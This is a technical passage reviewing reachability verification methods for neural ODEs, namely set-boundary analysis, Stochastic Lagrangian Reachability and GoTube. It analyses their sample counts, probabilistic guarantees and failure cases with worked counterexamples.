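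The failure occurs even with a single input x and one padded coordinate a. Let dx/dt = 0 and da/dt = 5(x − x³), with x between −1 and 1 and a = 0 at the start. The centre stays at (0, 0), and at t = 1 the two ends of the segment are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each a distance of 1 from the centre. The input 0.6 ends at (0.6, 1.92), about twice as far from the centre. Searching only the two ends would therefore give about half the true radius.

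One could perturb the padded coordinates as well, which makes the input set a solid ball and restores the theorem. But the surface of that ball has at least as many dimensions as the original inputs, so nothing is saved. (A dependence on x(0) is the same problem in disguise: store x(0) as extra coordinates that never change, and the set of starting states is again flat.)

This also affects controllers. The cartpole benchmarks in the previous section perturb the neuron states as well as the cart and pole. If the neurons always started from the same values, the input set would be flat, and examining only its rim would not be enough.

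In a general neural ODE, the layers before and after the ODE matter too. Convolutions before the ODE often produce more features than there are pixels, which again gives a flat set. A linear layer after the ODE causes no problem, because every interior state has neighbours with higher and lower scores. A linear score therefore has its extremes on the boundary, as does the difference between two such scores.

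A nonlinear layer can move the worst case inside. Suppose f = 0, so that the reachable set is still the interval from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units compute the score

max(0, y − 0.3) + max(0, 0.3 − y) = |y − 0.3|.

Suppose also that the label changes when the score falls below 0.2. The unperturbed input 0 has a score of 0.3, and the surface points have scores of 1.3 and 0.7. All three keep the label, but it changes for every input between 0.1 and 0.5. The safe procedure is to enclose the reachable set in a solid shape, then pass the whole shape through the remaining layers.

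### How much work the surface saves

The surface has one dimension fewer than the ball, so n − 1 angles are enough to describe a point on it. This reduces the number of samples needed by less than the drop in dimension might suggest. Suppose that each trajectory accounts for all inputs within δ₀/10 of its starting point. Dividing the volume of the ball, or the area of its surface, by the part that one trajectory covers gives a lower bound on the number of trajectories needed. The actual number is higher because the covered regions overlap.

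| Dimension | To cover the whole ball | To cover only the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 860 billion |

In twelve dimensions, examining only the surface reduces the count by just 14%, because 72% of the ball's volume lies within a tenth of the radius of the surface. The count is impossibly large because it grows exponentially with dimension, and it still does when only the surface is examined. The limit that Gruenbacher and colleagues prove on the number of iterations of their sampling algorithm is also exponential in n.

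Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that some of this growth is unavoidable. They consider methods that see only the end states of independent random inputs and have to reconstruct the reachable set to within a distance r. In the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, any such method needs on the order of

(e^(mT) · R / 2r)ⁿ / (ρκ)

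samples. Here m is the one-sided constant from the opening section and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the input set. The factor ρ measures how evenly the samples are spread, and κ is the smallest share of a small ball around any input that lies inside the input set. Wherever the result applies, the bracket is larger than 8, so each added dimension multiplies the number by more than 8. A contracting flow, with negative m, needs fewer samples.

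Sharp corners need more samples. At the tip of a 15-degree corner in the plane, κ is 1/24, compared with about 1/2 at a smooth edge. At a corner of an n-dimensional box, κ is 2⁻ⁿ, which is one reason random sampling works better for balls than for boxes.

Liu and colleagues sample the whole input set and reconstruct its full image, so their lower bound does not directly cover a search for a single radius on the surface. It also does not cover methods that use other information, such as gradients of the flow or a proven Lipschitz constant. It does rule out settling the question in high dimensions with few samples of end states alone.

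### Set-boundary analysis

The boundary theorem is just as useful without sampling, because a sound method can enclose the trajectories that start on the boundary of the input set and ignore the rest. *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* (2017) introduced this approach for ordinary differential equations. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) extended it to neural networks, including neural ODEs. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) is a longer version with more experiments.

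The input set is an n-dimensional box, whose boundary consists of 2n flat faces. On each face, one coordinate is fixed at its lower or upper limit and the others vary. For example, the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] has four faces: {0} × [0, 1], {1} × [0, 1], [0, 1] × {0} and [0, 1] × {1}. Each face is itself a box with one side of zero width, so existing tools accept it as an input set without modification.

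1. Split the boundary into faces and, if necessary, each face into smaller pieces.
2. Enclose the states reachable from each piece.
3. If all the enclosures lie inside the safe set, return "Safe". Otherwise return "Unknown".

For neural ODEs, Liang and colleagues use CORA for the second step, a MATLAB toolbox that represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a kind of many-sided box, made up of all the points you get by starting at a centre point and adding multiples of several fixed vectors, with each multiple kept within a range.

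If the safe set has no holes, enclosures that cover only the boundary of the reachable set are enough to prove the whole set safe. Suppose the boundary lies in the safe set but some reachable state y inside does not. Because the safe set has no holes, a path leads from y to points arbitrarily far away without entering the safe set. The reachable set is bounded, so the path has to leave it, and it can only leave through the boundary. It would then cross the boundary at an unsafe point, which contradicts the assumption that the whole boundary is safe. The argument holds at each time separately, so it works for a reachtube as well as for the final output.

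The safe set must have no holes, but the condition Liang and colleagues give for this is slightly too weak. They require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that any closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This is enough in the plane. In three dimensions, however, the space between two concentric spheres is simply connected and still has a cavity. If that space is the safe set, a solid ball of reachable states could have its surface in the safe set and its middle in the unsafe cavity. The convex safe sets in their experiments do not have this problem.

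An obstacle surrounded by safe states needs an extra check, because the reachable set may contain the obstacle even if the boundary enclosures all miss it. If they do miss it and the obstacle is in one piece, it is enough to run the neural ODE backwards from any point of the obstacle. If the run ends outside the input set, no reachable state lies in the obstacle. If it ends inside, the whole obstacle is reachable.

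Whether examining only the boundary takes less computation depends on how finely the input set must be split. Dividing every side of an n-dimensional box into k parts gives kⁿ pieces for the whole set and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ for its boundary, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when k is greater than 2n. In a small feedforward network with two inputs, interval arithmetic needed k = 100 to prove safety, which meant 10,000 pieces for the whole square and 400 for its boundary. In twelve dimensions, the two counts are equal at k = 24, where each exceeds 10¹⁶.

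Regardless of the count, the enclosure is also tighter for a face than for the whole box, because a face has no width in one direction and so the nonlinear terms of f vary less over it. For a linear f, there is no such gain, because zonotopes follow a linear flow almost exactly and the convex hull of a box's faces is the box itself.

### Experiments on neural ODEs

Liang and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional spiral and a twelve-dimensional cartpole. The spiral's input set is the square [1.5, 2.5] × [−0.5, 0.5], and its state at T = 6 must lie in [−0.08, 0.9] × [−1.5, −0.3]. They split the whole square in one version and only its boundary in the other, using smaller and smaller pieces until they could prove this with each.

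| Parts per side | Whole square: pieces | Time (s) | Boundary: pieces | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 4 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 32.0 | 8 | 106.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 111.7 | 12 | 159.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 235.0 | 16 | 220.8 (safe) |
| 5 | 25 | 325.3 | | |
| 6 | 36 | 477.5 | | |
| 7 | 49 | 671.3 (safe) | | |
| All rounds | | 1,856 | | 516 |

In the round with four parts per side, both versions had 16 pieces and took about the same time, but only the boundary version proved safety. Its advantage in that round therefore came entirely from tighter enclosures. In the coarser rounds the boundary version was slower, by a factor of nine at the start, so the total saving of 72% depends partly on how many rounds the whole-set version needed to succeed. The 2022 paper compares only the successful rounds, 221 seconds against 671, a saving of 67%.

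Sayed and colleagues, whose own tool splits inputs automatically, classify set-boundary analysis as a method without iterative refinement. That is true of the published algorithm, but the spiral experiment amounts to a refinement loop with uniform splitting.

For the cartpole, every coordinate of the input ranged from −0.001 to 0.001. The property required one of the twelve coordinates to be between 0.0545 and 0.1465 at T = 1.1, and another to be between 0.145 and 0.725. The run on the whole box failed to prove this, but the run on the boundary succeeded in about 7,400 seconds without splitting any faces.

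Two hours for 24 faces is about five minutes per face. This time is hard to judge because Liang and colleagues do not report trying to split the whole box. Cutting the box in half along one or two well-chosen coordinates would give two or four pieces, and might have been enough in a fraction of the time.

The papers plot the enclosures, but a successful proof also limits their size. The spiral's boundary enclosures fit within a rectangle of 0.98 by 1.2, about as large as the input square. The cartpole's fit within 0.092 by 0.58 in the two coordinates that matter, compared with 0.002 at the start. These are upper limits, and part of the growth is surely real. Still, each face of a twelve-dimensional box has non-zero width in eleven dimensions, so the wrapping effect remains in nearly every dimension.

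The percentage of time saved also seems to shrink as the dimension rises. On feedforward networks, the boundary version took 72% less time with two inputs but about 35% less with three. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the piece counts also suggest one. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) combines the boundary idea with interval bounds, which are looser than zonotopes but faster to compute.

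### Networks that are not invertible

An ordinary network may fold its input set, so that interior inputs end up on the boundary of the output set. Liang and colleagues therefore discard only the part of the interior where no folding occurs. They divide the input box into small pieces and use interval arithmetic to bound the determinant of the network's Jacobian on each. Where the bounds exclude zero, the network is locally invertible. They discard these pieces unless they touch the edge of the box, and enclose the outputs of the rest.

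The remaining region includes the boundary of the removed part. If all outputs from the remaining region are safe, the earlier path argument shows that the removed part is safe too. In one example with two inputs, 31,473 of 40,000 pieces passed the determinant test, and only 9,071 needed the reachability calculation.

The saving in time is more modest because the test itself takes time. On another network, proving safety took 47.3 seconds with the whole input set and 35.6 seconds with part of it removed, including 10.4 seconds to compute the determinants. The test also requires derivatives, so it can't be used on ReLU networks.

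A non-zero determinant does not guarantee that the network is one-to-one on the region, although Liang and colleagues infer that it does. For example, the map from (u, v) to (eᵘ cos v, eᵘ sin v) has a non-zero determinant everywhere but sends (u, v) and (u, v + 2π) to the same point. The method does not need a one-to-one map, however. As in the proof for the flow, it is enough that interior points go to interior points, and local invertibility guarantees that.

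The 2023 version uses this weaker property, called openness, to cover layers that reduce the number of coordinates. Such a layer cannot be invertible, but it is open if its weight matrix has full rank and its activation function is continuous and strictly increasing. A stack of such layers is open if no layer is wider than the one before. Some boundary inputs may then map to the interior of the output set, which only adds a little unnecessary work, because every boundary point of the output set still comes from a boundary input.

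In a general neural ODE, a flow followed by open layers is open as a whole, so it is still enough to examine the boundary of the ODE's input set. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU layers are open if their output is no wider than their input. The ReLU score in the earlier counterexample violates both conditions because its hidden layer is wider than its input state and ReLU is constant for negative inputs.

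If only some of the layers qualify, the method encloses the output of the others in a solid box and restarts from that box's faces. Liang and colleagues tried this on a network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 units. They passed the full input square through the first layer, which widens, enclosed the result in a four-dimensional box and continued with its eight faces. The two output ranges were 5% and 10% narrower than those from interval arithmetic on whole sets.

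For larger networks with random weights and up to 80 inputs, the paper combines the boundary method with DeepZ, a zonotope tool for feedforward networks. Its text reports that the output ranges shrank by 25% to 40% on average, but the averages in its tables range from 2% to 23%. The reductions were smallest on the two networks with 80 inputs, where each face still has 79 dimensions of non-zero width.

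## Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability: a global search with proven caps

Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), which Gruenbacher and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2021, searches the surface of the input ball by random sampling. It still uses interval arithmetic, but only to work out how much can be inferred from one trajectory about the inputs near its starting point.

Let d(x) be the distance at time t between the trajectories that start at x and at the centre x₀, measured in LRT-NG's volume-minimising metric Â. Let m\* be the largest value of d on the surface, x\* an input that attains it, and m̄ the largest distance found so far. (The paper minimises −d, so its formulas have the opposite signs.) The user chooses a tightness factor μ, such as 1.1, and a failure probability γ. The search then runs as follows.

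1. Draw a random input from the surface and compute its trajectory.
2. If the input lies outside all existing caps, climb from it along the gradient of d to a local maximum, and add that point to the list of visited points.
3. Update m̄ if the new distance is larger.
4. Draw a cap around the new points, small enough that no distance inside can exceed μm̄. If m̄ has risen, redraw all the caps, since they can now be larger.
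5. Compute the probability that some cap contains x\*. If it is at least 1 − γ, stop and report the radius μm̄. Otherwise return to step 1.

If a cap contains x\*, then m\* is at most μm̄, and the ball of radius μm̄ in the metric Â contains every reachable state. SLR repeats the search for each time in the reachtube. These searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

The random inputs must be distributed uniformly over the surface area, because step 5 compares the areas of caps. SLR describes a point on the surface by n − 1 angles, like latitude and longitude on a globe, but drawing those angles uniformly would crowd the samples near the poles. In three dimensions, a third of the samples would land within 30 degrees of a pole, a region that covers 13% of the surface. The usual solution is to draw n independent normally distributed numbers and scale the resulting vector to length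 δ₀.

### The gradient

Angles are more useful for the climb, since changing them keeps the input on the surface. The chain rule gives the gradient of the distance with respect to the angles φ:

∂d/∂φ = uᵀ · F(t, x) · ∂x/∂φ, with u = ÂᵀÂ (χ(t, x) − χ(t, x₀)) / d(x).

The last factor is how the input moves as the angles change. The deformation gradient F converts this into a movement of the end state, and u picks out the part that increases the distance.

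In the two-dimensional linear system from the earlier sections, with δ₀ = 0.1, t = 1 and Euclidean distance, SLR might first draw the input (0.1, 0) relative to the centre. That input's trajectory ends 0.037 from the centre's, in the direction (1, 0). Increasing the input's angle moves the input by (0, 0.1) per radian, which F maps to (0.147, 0.037), so the distance grows by 0.147 per radian. SLR adds a multiple of this gradient to the angle and repeats until the distance hardly changes. It stops at 77 degrees, where the distance is 0.156, the true maximum.

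SLR obtains F by integrating the variational equation alongside the trajectory. Neural ODE training often uses the adjoint method, which integrates the state forwards and then a second equation backwards to find the gradient. SLR needs no backward pass, and Gruenbacher and colleagues conclude that this halves the running time.

That saving is doubtful in more than a few dimensions, because F has n² entries. The forward method integrates n + n² equations in one pass. The adjoint method integrates n equations forwards and about 2n backwards, since it tracks the sensitivity of a single number, the distance. By this count, the two methods integrate the same number of equations when n = 2. For the 12-dimensional cartpole, the forward method integrates 156 equations and the adjoint method 36.

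### The size of a cap

Let λ be an upper bound on the stretching factor near x. The trajectories from x and from a neighbour y end at most λ‖y − x‖ apart, so by the triangle inequality

d(y) ≤ d(x) + λ‖y − x‖.

The right side stays below μm̄ as long as y is within

r = (μm̄ − d(x)) / λ

of x. The cap is the part of the surface within this radius. Since λ is a proven bound, the statement about each cap is a proof too, and chance enters only through the positions of the caps.

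The formula also shows why climbing helps, since finding one higher maximum enlarges every cap, including those around earlier samples. In the example, λ = 1.558. Without the climb, m̄ would be the first sample's distance, 0.037, and that sample's cap would have a radius of 0.0024 and cover 0.75% of the circle. After the climb raises m̄ to 0.156, the same cap has a radius of 0.086 and covers 28%.

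Finding λ is harder because computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable in general. Any upper bound is enough, however, so SLR encloses the deformation gradients in an interval matrix and bounds its norm, as LRT-NG does. The bound has to hold on a region that contains the cap, but the cap's size depends on λ. SLR therefore starts with the whole input ball and shrinks the region step by step.

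Suppose that μm̄ − d(x) = 0.02 and that the bound for a region of radius s is λ = 1 + 10s. The whole ball, with s = 0.1, gives λ = 2 and r = 0.010. The next region has radius s = 0.055, halfway between 0.010 and 0.1, which gives λ = 1.55 and r = 0.013. Further rounds approach r = 0.017. The algorithm stops only when the region is at least as large as the cap, so the final λ is valid for the cap.

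Every round needs another interval integration from time 0 to t, and a new maximum changes the radii of all caps. Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest that using one λ for the whole ball may be faster, and Neubauer does this in her dissertation's version of SLR. Recomputing a cap's radius then takes one subtraction and one division.

(The paper's theorem asks for the largest stretching factor on the cap itself, which is not quite enough. The straight line from x to y runs through the inside of the ball, where the flow may stretch more. An interval bound over a box that contains the cap covers that line as well.)

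The wrapping effect does not inflate SLR's reported radius, but it does inflate the interval matrix used to compute λ, which must be propagated from time 0 to t. The paper's statement that SLR avoids the wrapping effect because it uses interval arithmetic only locally therefore holds only for the radius. A larger λ makes the caps smaller, so SLR needs more samples. If λ becomes infinite, the caps shrink to points and the search never ends. Smaller regions delay this only slightly, as smaller input balls do for LRT-NG.

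### When the search stops

If all caps had the same radius, the probability in step 5 would be easy to find. A cap contains x\* exactly when its centre lands within that radius of x\*, which happens with probability p, the fraction of the surface that one cap covers. After N independent samples, the probability that at least one cap contains x\* is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In practice the caps differ in size, and SLR uses 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − p_N), where pᵢ is the share of the surface covered by the cap around the i-th random sample. The formula excludes caps around the points where climbs end, because those points are not random.

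The radii depend on where the samples land, but this formula treats them as fixed before sampling. A sample close to x\* has a d(x) close to the maximum and gets a small cap, while a sample with a small d(x) gets a large one. The large caps raise the computed probability even though they are centered away from x\*.

The linear example shows how large the error can be. With m̄ already at its maximum, the formula reaches 99% after about 28 random samples. A cap contains one of the two farthest inputs, which lie opposite each other, only if the cap's centre is within about 6 degrees of that input. The chance of this is 6.7% per sample, so the probability after 28 samples is about 85%, and reaching 99% takes 67 samples. The reported radius is still correct here because the first climb found the maximum. On a surface with many local maxima, a climb may end at a lower one, and SLR does not climb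 from inside an existing cap.

### The convergence theorem and the number of samples

The convergence theorem does not depend on this formula, because its proof replaces all the radii by a single lower limit. No visited point has a distance above m̄, and m̄ is at least the distance d(x₁) of the first random sample, so every cap has a radius of at least

r_min = (μ − 1) d(x₁) / λ.

Later samples do not affect r_min. Each lands within r_min of x\* with the same positive probability, so the chance that all of them miss falls to zero as the number of samples grows. This proves the theorem that, for any γ, there is a number of samples after which μm̄ ≥ m\* with probability at least 1 − γ.

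To find that number, let q be the share of the surface within r_min of x\*. The chance of N misses, (1 − q)ᴺ, has to be at most γ, which gives

N_max = ln γ / ln(1 − q).

The paper underestimates q slightly by replacing the curved cap with a flat disc of radius ρ:

q = Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2)) · (ρ/δ₀)ⁿ⁻¹, with ρ = r_min · √(1 − r_min²/(4δ₀²)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. N_max is an upper limit on the number of samples SLR needs for its guarantee.

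If a flow stretches all directions equally, every surface point ends at the distance λδ₀, and with μ = 1.1, r_min is a tenth of δ₀. For γ = 0.01, the sample limit N_max is 143 in two dimensions, where q = 0.0318, and 3.6 × 10¹⁰ in ten dimensions, where q is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table gives N_max for the same flow and γ with other tightness factors.

| Dimension | μ = 1.01 | μ = 1.1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 |
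|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,445 | 143 | 28 | 15 |
| 3 | 184,000 | 1,845 | 77 | 23 |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 24,400 | 128 |
| 12 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10¹² | 114,000 | 189 |

These are the smallest values of N_max that any flow can have. No surface point can end farther away than λδ₀, so r_min is never larger than (μ − 1)δ₀. In the linear example with Euclidean distance, where the first sample had a distance of only 0.037, N_max is 611 instead of 143. When the same flow is measured in Â, N_max is 143 again, because a linear flow stretches equally in all directions in this metric.

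Even this simple flow needs many samples, because the sampled distances and λ allow for a narrow peak in any gap between the caps. The first trajectory already ends at the maximum distance, and all the others only rule out a larger distance elsewhere on the surface.

In two dimensions, random placement also uses more inputs than necessary. SLR needs 143 random inputs for 99% confidence, while 32 evenly spaced inputs would cover the whole circle with caps and give a sound guarantee, because the bound on each cap is proven. Random points are easier to generate, though. Spreading points evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions is difficult and would still take billions of them.

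Raising the confidence increases N_max slowly, because N_max depends on the logarithm of γ. Cutting the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only 4.5 times as many samples. A loose λ increases N_max far more. If the interval bound is twice the true stretching factor, r_min halves and N_max grows about 500-fold in ten dimensions.

The paper also gives a simplified growth rate, proportional to (δ₀/r_min)²ⁿ. This overstates the difficulty, because the exact formula grows roughly as (δ₀/r_min)ⁿ⁻¹. For the ten-dimensional example, the simplified rate is on the order of 10²⁰, while the exact formula gives 3.6 × 10¹⁰. Both grow exponentially with n, and Gruenbacher and colleagues say that finding a better rate is the main task for future work.

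They propose starting with a large μ to limit the work. If the resulting ball contains no unsafe states, SLR can go on to the next time. Otherwise, it lowers μ and continues with the samples it already has. According to the table, this could work well in high dimensions when the safety margin is wide. With μ = 2 in ten dimensions, 128 samples are enough, but the ball can have up to twice the necessary radius and up to 1,024 times the necessary volume.

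### What the guarantee covers

SLR encloses the reachable set in an ellipsoid, so more samples cannot make the bound follow the set's true shape. The paper says that the result converges to the smallest ellipsoid containing the reachable set, but SLR fixes the centre and metric in advance, and an ellipsoid with another centre or shape may be smaller. Also, for a fixed μ, the reported radius approaches μm\*, which at μ = 1.1 in twelve dimensions gives about three times the necessary volume. Moving μ towards 1 tightens the bound but sends N_max to infinity. The paper allows μ = 1, but its theorem fails there because r_min is zero. Neubauer requires μ to be greater than 1.

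The reported radius has to be μm̄. The paper's text uses this value, but its pseudocode returns m̄, which would usually make the ball too small. Since m̄ is the distance of an actual trajectory, it never exceeds m\*, so a ball of radius m̄ contains the reachable set only if the search has found the exact maximum. Neubauer's version of the algorithm returns μm̄.

A more serious problem is that the confidence 1 − γ holds for each reachable-set enclosure but not necessarily for the whole reachtube. Gruenbacher and colleagues write that it holds for the tube because the tube is a series of these enclosures, but each enclosure has its own chance of being wrong. With enclosures at k times, the probabilities of failure may add up to kγ, so the guarantee for the tube is only 1 − kγ. For γ = 0.01 and k = 100, this is zero. If the searches are independent and each fails with probability exactly 0.01,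 all 100 succeed with a probability of 37%.

The remedy is to run every search with failure probability γ/k, where k is the number of time points. A user who wants 99% confidence in a tube with 100 time points therefore has to ask for 99.99% at each one. Because N_max grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks, this doubles N_max for 100 time points and multiplies it by 3.5 for 100,000, when γ = 0.01.

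Even with this correction, SLR gives only end enclosures. For the linear example, a tube with enclosures at t = 0 and t = 5 would miss the peak near t = 0.87. SLR lacks the step that Cyranka and colleagues used to cover such gaps in the 2018 version of LRT. Bounding the speed of the trajectories could cover them. For example, if the speed is at most 2 and the enclosures are 0.01 time units apart, no state moves more than 0.01 from its position at the nearest chosen time. But proving the speed bound would itself require a sound full enclosure.

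The theorem also assumes exact trajectories, but SLR computes its distances with an ordinary numerical solver, and γ does not account for the solver's errors. These errors are probably tiny compared with the 10% margin that μ = 1.1 adds, but in a chaotic system they grow at the same rate as the perturbations.

### An implementation that ran out of time

The 2021 paper contains no experiments, although its introduction says that the approach "scales up to large-scale, real-life Neural ODEs". Neubauer later called SLR purely theoretical. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues reported in *GoTube* (2022) that they had tried to implement it. They first had to fix inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients. After that, the enclosures did not blow up, but the computation took too long even on low-dimensional benchmarks such as the three-dimensional Dubins car. They give no running times, and they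 could not use SLR on their high-dimensional benchmarks.

The paper does not explain the vanishing gradients, but the method suggests two reasons. First, in the metric Â, a linear flow sends every surface point to the same distance, so d is constant and its gradient is zero everywhere. A smooth flow is nearly linear on a small input ball, so the metric that makes the caps most efficient also makes the gradient nearly zero. Second, the gradient is proportional to δ₀, while the angles range over several radians. If the example started from a radius of 0.0001, as in the neural cartpole benchmarks, the gradient would be 0.000147 per radian, and a typical learning rate would hardly move the angle.

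Gruenbacher and colleagues name three causes for the excessive running time:

- interval arithmetic, which limits how far the method can scale because it has to supply a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant;
- gradient descent, which in practice takes more computation than a simple local search;
- the overhead of propagating many initial states.

The interval bound is probably the main cause on the Dubins car. With an exact λ and equal stretching, a three-dimensional system needs at most 1,845 samples at μ = 1.1, which any computer can handle. A bound on λ that is ten times too large raises that limit to 184,000 samples, and a bound that is a hundred times too large raises it to 18 million. Perturbations of the car's starting state also grow quickly and unevenly, which lowers r_min further.

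The other two causes multiply the work per sample. First, every step of a climb integrates F along with the trajectory. Counting the equations integrated, a 20-step climb in twelve dimensions takes as much work as 260 plain trajectories, each of which could have been another sample. Second, SLR discards its samples at the end of each search, so the next search must integrate all its trajectories from time 0. With 100 evenly spaced times and the same number of trajectories at each, this takes about 50 times as much integration as following one set of samples through the whole tube.

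Faster hardware and shared trajectories can reduce the work per sample, but not the number of samples that a loose λ requires. Replacing the interval bound with a smaller estimate would reduce that number, but the caps would no longer be proven.

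## GoTube: replacing the proven Lipschitz bound with a sampled one

GoTube searches the surface of the input ball as SLR does, but without interval arithmetic. It uses the samples to estimate the limit that SLR proves on how much the flow stretches around each sample. Gruenbacher and colleagues posted the method in July 2021 and presented it at AAAI in 2022. GoTube produced ten-second tubes for neural cartpole controllers, while LRT-NG's tubes lasted at most one second, but its stated confidence has much weaker support than SLR's.

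### One time step

1. Draw a batch of random inputs from the surface of the input ball.
2. Integrate the centre and all the inputs to the next time, along with the deformation gradient F of each input.
3. Record each input's distance d(x) from the centre's trajectory, the largest distance m̄, and each stretching factor λ = ‖F(t, x)‖.
4. Estimate Δλ, a limit on how much λ changes per unit of distance between inputs.
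5. Compute a cap around each input, and from the sizes of the caps the probability that one of them contains the farthest input x\*.
6. If this probability is below 1 − γ, add another batch, bring it forward from time 0 and repeat steps 3 to 5. Otherwise report the radius μm̄ and go on to the next time with the same inputs.

The cap formula extends SLR's. At a distance s from x, the stretching factor is at most λ + Δλ·s, if Δλ is a valid limit. Within a cap of radius r it is therefore at most λ + Δλ·r, and d can rise by at most (λ + Δλ·r)·r between x and the edge of the cap. No distance in the cap exceeds μm̄ if

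λr + Δλr² = μm̄ − d(x),

which gives

r = (−λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ(μm̄ − d(x)))) / (2Δλ).

Suppose again that μm̄ − d(x) = 0.02 and that the stretching factor is 1 at x and rises by 10 per unit of distance. SLR approached r = 0.017 through repeated interval integrations, and this formula gives the same value at once. With Δλ = 100 the radius would be 0.010. With Δλ = 0 the equation reduces to SLR's and gives 0.02. (The formula is slightly cautious, because adding up the stretching along the way gives Δλr²/2 instead of Δλr².)

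GoTube also does less work per sample than SLR. It makes no gradient climbs and uses the time saved for more samples, which it integrates in parallel on a graphics processor. Each sample continues from its last position, so extending the tube does not require starting again from time 0. Gruenbacher and colleagues found that every time step after the first took roughly the same time, so the running time grew linearly with the horizon.

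GoTube's caps do not shrink to nothing over long horizons, as SLR's do when the interval bound becomes infinite. If a flow stretches everything a thousandfold, the sampled distances and the sampled λ both grow by that factor, so r stays the same.

### Estimating Δλ

Call |λ_a − λ_b| / ‖a − b‖ the slope between two inputs a and b. The largest slope over all pairs would make every cap valid, but no one can compute it. In the appendix to the December 2021 preprint, Gruenbacher and colleagues use a high quantile of randomly sampled slopes instead:

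1. Draw m random pairs of inputs and keep the largest of their m slopes. Call this number X.
2. Repeat this n times. Let F̂(x) be the share of the n results that are at most x.
3. Fit a generalized extreme-value distribution G to F̂. Maxima of many independent draws approach a curve of this family if they settle on any curve at all.
4. Find D, the largest amount by which G exceeds F̂ anywhere.
5. Lower the fitted curve to F_L = G − D − ε, where ε = √(ln(1/γ̂) / 2n) and γ̂ = 1 − √(1 − γ).
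6. Let Δλ be the point where F_L reaches √(1 − γ).

The term ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For n independent draws from any distribution, the probability that F̂ exceeds the true distribution function by more than ε anywhere is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to γ̂ gives the ε in step 5. With probability at least √(1 − γ), F_L then lies below the true distribution function everywhere, so Δλ is at least the true √(1 − γ) quantile of X. A new value of X is below that quantile with probability √(1 − γ). Multiplying the two probabilities shows that a new X is at most Δλ with probability at least 1 − γ.

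The lemma holds for random pairs, but the extreme-value fit does not tighten its bound. By the definition of D, the curve G − D never rises above F̂, so one could use F̂ − ε directly, which is just as valid and never looser.

### How many slopes the lemma needs

Since G never exceeds 1, F_L never exceeds 1 − ε − D. To reach √(1 − γ) at all, ε + D has to be at most γ̂. Even with a perfect fit, where D = 0, this requires

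n ≥ ln(1/γ̂) / (2γ̂²).

For 99% confidence, γ̂ is about 0.005 and n is about 105,000. A misfit of D = 0.001 raises n to 164,000, and if D exceeds γ̂, no number of samples is enough. The convergence theorem requires more samples, about 475,000, because it allots half of the permitted failure probability to the caps' positions and applies the lemma with the other half.

The inequality is wasteful here because it controls the whole curve, while GoTube needs only one quantile. A simpler rule is to set Δλ to the largest of n independent values of X. All n values fall below the √(1 − γ) quantile with probability (1 − γ)^(n/2), so n only has to be large enough to make this probability at most γ̂.

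| Failure probability γ | Values of X needed by the lemma, perfect fit | Values needed if Δλ is the largest X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 564 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 2,867 | 144 |
| 0.01 | 105,000 | 1,054 |
| 0.001 | 15.2 million | 15,200 |

The last row matters for whole tubes because the algorithm applies γ to each time separately, as SLR does. GoTube reuses its samples, so failures at different times tend to coincide, but in the worst case their probabilities add up. However, in the instructions for the released program, Gruenbacher and colleagues write that γ = 0.1 gives a reachtube with 90% confidence. Neubauer and Grosu's later review, *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Models with Lagrangian Techniques*, likewise describes the probability of bounding the true maximum "at every timestep".

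One example in the instructions is a one-second cartpole tube with γ = 0.05 and an enclosure every 0.02 seconds. To be 95% sure of all 50 enclosures, the user would need γ = 0.001 for each. In SLR this correction raises the number of samples only logarithmically, but the number of values the lemma requires rises from 2,867 to 15.2 million.

### The farthest input is not a random draw

A more basic problem is that the lemma limits the slope between two randomly drawn inputs, but the proof applies that limit to the slope between a sample x and the farthest input x\*. That input is fixed rather than randomly drawn, and it is unusual because the flow tends to stretch most where the distance peaks.

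A twelve-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let dx/dt = g(x)·x, where g depends only on the direction of x. Suppose g is 0 except within 30 degrees of one direction, and rises steadily to ln 3 at the centre of this cone. The unperturbed input is 0, which never moves. By t = 1, inputs outside the cone have not moved either, while inputs along its central direction have tripled their distance from 0. The vector field changes gradually, with a Lipschitz constant below 3.

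In twelve dimensions, a cone this wide covers only 0.0065% of the sphere, so about 99.99% of random pairs have both points outside it and a slope of 0. With m = 1, the 99.5% quantile of the slopes is therefore 0, and Δλ would be 0 even if the slope distribution were known exactly.

Now let μ = 2 and γ = 0.01. The cap around an input outside the cone then covers about 4.1% of the sphere, so GoTube needs about 110 samples to satisfy its stopping rule. In about 99% of runs, all of these samples miss the cone. GoTube then computes λ = 1 at every sample and reports a radius of 2δ₀ with a stated confidence of 99%, although the true radius is 3δ₀.

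SLR would avoid this error because its proven bound has to allow for the largest stretching factor in the cone, which is about 7.5. Its caps would therefore be much smaller and its search much longer. GoTube could also find the cone if it checked the distances of the more than 200,000 inputs needed for the slope estimate, but those inputs would miss a narrower cone.

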